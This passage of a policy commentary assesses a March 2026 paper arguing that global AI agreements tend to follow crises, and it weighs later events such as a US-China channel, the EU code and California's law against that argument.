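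They do not want a crisis, but most of their advice is about preparing for one. They advise governments to have draft treaties ready, agree in advance which risks are unacceptable, and give their testing institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency. They also recommend back-channels between rivals, like the Cold War hotlines.

The paper came out in March 2026, and events since then partly support it. After a summer of AI hacking incidents, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel of the kind it recommends, and leaders who had been silent about frontier risk began to speak about it. But they have produced only voluntary texts so far. One could reply that the incidents were too small, but that reply would fit any failure, so the theory is hard to disprove. The EU code and California's law also count against it to some extent, because lawmakers completed both in 2025, without a crisis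 and when the danger was getting little attention at summits. However, the paper is about global agreements, and neither of these is one.

The disagreement with Velasco and colleagues is also smaller than it seems, since both groups want the technical work done before leaders need it. A permanent track on advanced AI would not have persuaded Trump's officials to accept thresholds in 2025, but it might have produced a draft for them by 2026, when they began to worry about what Anthropic's model could do.
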